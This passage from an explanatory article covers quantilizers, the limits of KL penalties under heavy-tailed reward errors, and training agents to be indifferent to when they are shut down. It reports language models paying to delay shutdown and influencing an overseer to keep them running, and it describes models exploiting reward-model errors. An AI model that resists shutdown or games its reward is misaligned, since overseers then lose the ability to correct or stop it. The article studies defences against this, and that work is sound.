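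He also doubts that errors in training will produce goals extreme enough to support the third claim. The standard examples involve simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence that had to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition showed that the preferences models express may have no detectable effect on their work.

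### Quantilizers

Developers who accept that the utility function may be wrong could limit how far the agent departs from behaviour that is already fairly safe. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed an agent of this kind, called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a reference policy, such as a model of what a careful person would do, and ranks that policy's actions by estimated utility. It then draws an action at random from the best fraction q. With q = 0.01, it draws from the best 1% of what the person might do.

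Within that fraction, the quantilizer keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Their original total is q, so rescaling divides each of them by q. For every action,

π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q,

where π₀ is the reference policy. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives

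Σ π(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(a) × c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, so that harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. If a careful person would cause a disaster once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000 choices. The bound holds even if the faulty utility function ranks every disastrous action highest, and the designer doesn't need to know which actions those are.

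The gain in utility depends on how much the reference policy's actions vary. The next table assumes that their estimated utilities follow a bell curve.

| q | Average estimated utility, in standard deviations above the reference policy | Highest chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible risk by ten but adds less utility than the previous cut. A moderate q is therefore usually a better trade-off than a very small one.

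Drawing N actions from the reference policy and taking the best is a simple way to get the same guarantee. The agent can choose an action only if it is among the N draws, so no action becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Drawing 100 actions gives the same limit as q = 0.01. Ordinary softmax has no fixed limit, because the weight it gives an action grows exponentially with the action's estimated value. An error of 20 in the value of C therefore did far more harm than an error of 2 would have, whereas a quantilizer's limit is the same for both.

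The guarantee can become useless when the agent acts many times. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the reference policy takes each with a probability of 1 in 100, so it causes the disaster once in a million runs. A quantilizer that uses q = 0.01 at each step can make each action up to 100 times as likely, so it could take all three every time.

The designer can avoid this by applying the quantilizer to whole plans. The chance of disaster is then at most 1 in 10,000, however many steps the plan has, but the agent gains much less. For instance, suppose a plan has 100 independent steps, and the utility of each step has a standard deviation of 1. The total has a standard deviation of 10, so picking from the best 1% of plans adds about 27 units. Picking from the best 1% of actions at every step would add about 267.

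The result also depends on a good reference policy. If the policy causes a disaster once in 100 choices, the limit at q = 0.01 is 100%, which is no protection. A uniform choice among possible computer programs would be a poor reference policy because useful programs are so rare. If only one in a billion is useful, nearly all of the best 1% are useless, and a q small enough to find the useful ones allows a billionfold increase in risk. Imitating people is more promising, but then a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does about as well as a person would on their best attempt in 100. That may not be enough for a developer who wants the AI to do things no person can do.

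### When a KL penalty isn't enough

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty than a quantilizer. The penalty limits the average departure from the reference policy, while a quantilizer limits the change in every action's probability. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this difference can be serious. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

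The reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Bell curves are light-tailed, while wealth is heavy-tailed, since a few people have thousands of times the average.

If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can get a huge average reward while hardly departing from the reference policy. It behaves normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produces a text whose reward is raised by an enormous error. We can raise the average reward by at least 10 by making texts with rewards above t occur with probability 10/t. The table gives the KL divergence this takes if the reference policy produces such texts with probability 1/t², which is heavy-tailed, or e⁻ᵗ, which is not.

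| Reward of the rare texts | How often the new model writes them | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that, for every heavy-tailed reward, the divergence shrinks towards zero as the rare texts become more extreme, while the average reward can be as high as we like. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the model's true utility stays close to that of the reference policy, even though its average reward is high. No finite β prevents this, because the penalty still goes to zero.

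A cap on each action's probability does prevent it. In the last row, the new model writes the extreme texts ten million times as often as the reference policy does, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could write them at most 100 times as often. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post about the same problem, points out that such a cap still gives positive utility when errors are heavy-tailed.

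Theoretical results are more encouraging when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent, both are light-tailed and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. They get similar results for an agent that conditions on a high reward. Its true utility grows if errors are light-tailed enough, but may not improve if they are heavy-tailed. But real errors probably aren't independent of quality, so these results don't guarantee that ordinary training is safe.

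To see which case applies in practice, they tested two reward models, programs that score texts during training. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly like a bell curve. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed, though a stronger search might find higher scores.

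Even with heavy tails, training may not find the policies in the proof, because they are only some of the many policies with high rewards. Developers can also cap the reward, which rules out the problem. But a cap may distort the goal where real outcomes are heavy-tailed, as they can be in stock trading.

### Choosing at random only about shutdown

Quantilizers and KL penalties make an agent's behaviour more random in general. An agent could instead randomise only over how long it runs before shutdown, and choose the best action in every other respect. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to do this. The agent is meant to have incomplete preferences, preferring some runs to others of the same length but having no preference between runs of different lengths.

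The agent should sometimes choose a short run and sometimes a long one, but never do a poor job in either. The softmax rule doesn't suit this purpose because it would also make the agent choose poor jobs some of the time.

Thornley and colleagues used a small grid containing coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run ends after four steps unless the agent enters a square with a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach in a short run is worth 2, and the best in a long run is worth 3. An agent rewarded only for collecting coins learns to press the button nearly every time.

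Their method groups runs into a series and lowers the reward for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. In run number i, the reward for a coin is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, N is how many earlier runs in the series had that length, and k is the number of possible lengths. They set λ to 0.9. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally valuable to begin with. After ten short runs in a row, another short run earns 0.59 times the usual reward, while a long one earns 1.69 times as much.

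The agent has no record of its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Like the absent-minded driver, it has to use the same probabilities every time. If it always collects as much as possible for the length it chooses, over 64 runs it earns about 19 by always choosing the same length and about 67 by tossing a fair coin. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest average reward over a series chooses evenly between lengths and collects as much as possible within each.

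They measured evenness by the entropy of the run length in bits, so that a fair coin scores 1. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it chose. These are the averages for ten agents of each kind:

| Training | Evenness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Coins only | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Adjusted reward | 0.995 | 0.900 |

An evenness of 0.995 corresponds to a split of roughly 54 to 46, and 0.199 to one of about 97 to 3. The agents learned to collect coins about as quickly under both rewards. A designer may not know m exactly in a realistic task, so Thornley and colleagues tried leaving it out. Evenness stayed above 0.5, meaning the split was no more lopsided than about 89 to 11, even when the coin for one length was worth ten times as much as the coin for the other.

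### Would such an agent resist shutdown half the time?

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that tosses a coin between short and long runs need not toss one between accepting and resisting shutdown. In real choices, the agent can't pick the length of its run directly. It can only change the probabilities, and it usually has to give something up to do so. Someone who is happy to decide by tossing a coin would be foolish to give anything up to bias it.

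Thornley (2025) makes the argument precise in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proving that under further conditions, an agent without preferences between trajectories of different lengths will compare options by adding up their value for each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. The agent then acts as if it couldn't influence when it will be shut down.

For example, suppose an AI is writing a speech. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, in which case the speech will score 4 out of 10, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, in which case it will score 9. The AI can spend some effort to cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but this lowers each score by 1.

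| Option | Early | Late | Expected score | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 13 |
| Pay to delay shutdown | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 11 |

A maximiser will give something up to delay shutdown, while an agent that compares the sums does not try to change the probability of shutdown. The argument assumes that resisting always means giving something up. If the agent that compares the sums sacrificed nothing by resisting, it would have no reason to avoid doing so.

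In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) first tested whether training on simple choices produces this behaviour in neural networks, using grids the networks hadn't seen during training. Agents trained with the adjusted reward had an evenness of about 0.75, compared with 0 for agents trained only on coins. They also scored higher on usefulness, at 0.74 compared with 0.64 to 0.67. Cullen and colleagues suggest that randomising kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

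They then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. Over 1,000 new prompts, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never a worse option. In a further test, the model could influence a human overseer to run for longer. The share of prompts on which it did so fell from 91% to 47%, but 47% is close to the 50% expected from choosing at random, so the test doesn't show that the model avoided interfering.

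A later write-up of the project, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, gives stronger evidence. It covers two larger models and 500 prompts like the speech example, in which delaying shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for each length.

| Model | Average chance of paying to delay shutdown | Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 62% | 59% |
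| Qwen3-8B, after | 30% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 23% | 0% |

Training moved both models well below 50%, so it did more than make their answers random. But Llama overgeneralised from the training and became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved the score for every length.

The trained Qwen model would pay to delay shutdown on about 1% of these prompts if it always gave its most likely answer, and on 30% if it sampled at a temperature of 1. At that higher rate, it would pay at least once in five independent chances 83% of the time. So developers could use random choice in training to remove a preference for longer runs, and then make the trained model safer by having it sample less randomly.

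### What does indifference to shutdown cost?

Thorstad's main objection is that this training makes agents much less useful than their scores suggest. The usefulness score compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. Suppose a short run can earn 1 coin and a long run 100. An agent that always chooses the long run gets 100 coins, and one that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5, yet both have perfect usefulness scores. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable.

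Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid. The dodger ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. In the same way, the agent does its best for each length but ignores its power to change the length.

The comparison identifies a real drawback, but the training is meant to make the agent ignore its ability to affect when shutdown comes. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley answers that in most settings the agent would act like a maximiser that is sure it lacks this ability. It would still try to do its work well and could still prefer to finish sooner. The drawback would be greatest in jobs where an agent has to look after itself. For instance, if running out of power counts as shutdown, a robot trained this way might not interrupt its work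 to recharge, and someone else would have to recharge it.

Thorstad also questions how much AI systems need this training. His dog will pick up something disgusting on a walk but drop it when told to, because the command changes what the dog prefers. An AI that cares about people's wishes might likewise generally prefer to stay on but still shut down when asked. A request to shut down is also evidence that something has gone wrong, which gives such an AI another reason to comply.

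This works only if the AI cares about people's wishes, and Thornley and colleagues intend their method for cases where it doesn't. An agent with bad goals might still accept shutdown if it had no preference about how long it ran. They argue that this lack of preference is easier to teach than good values, because the rule is simple and developers can observe the length of a run directly. Nobody has yet compared how well the two persist in unfamiliar situations, and the experiments so far have used small models, grid environments and multiple-choice questions.
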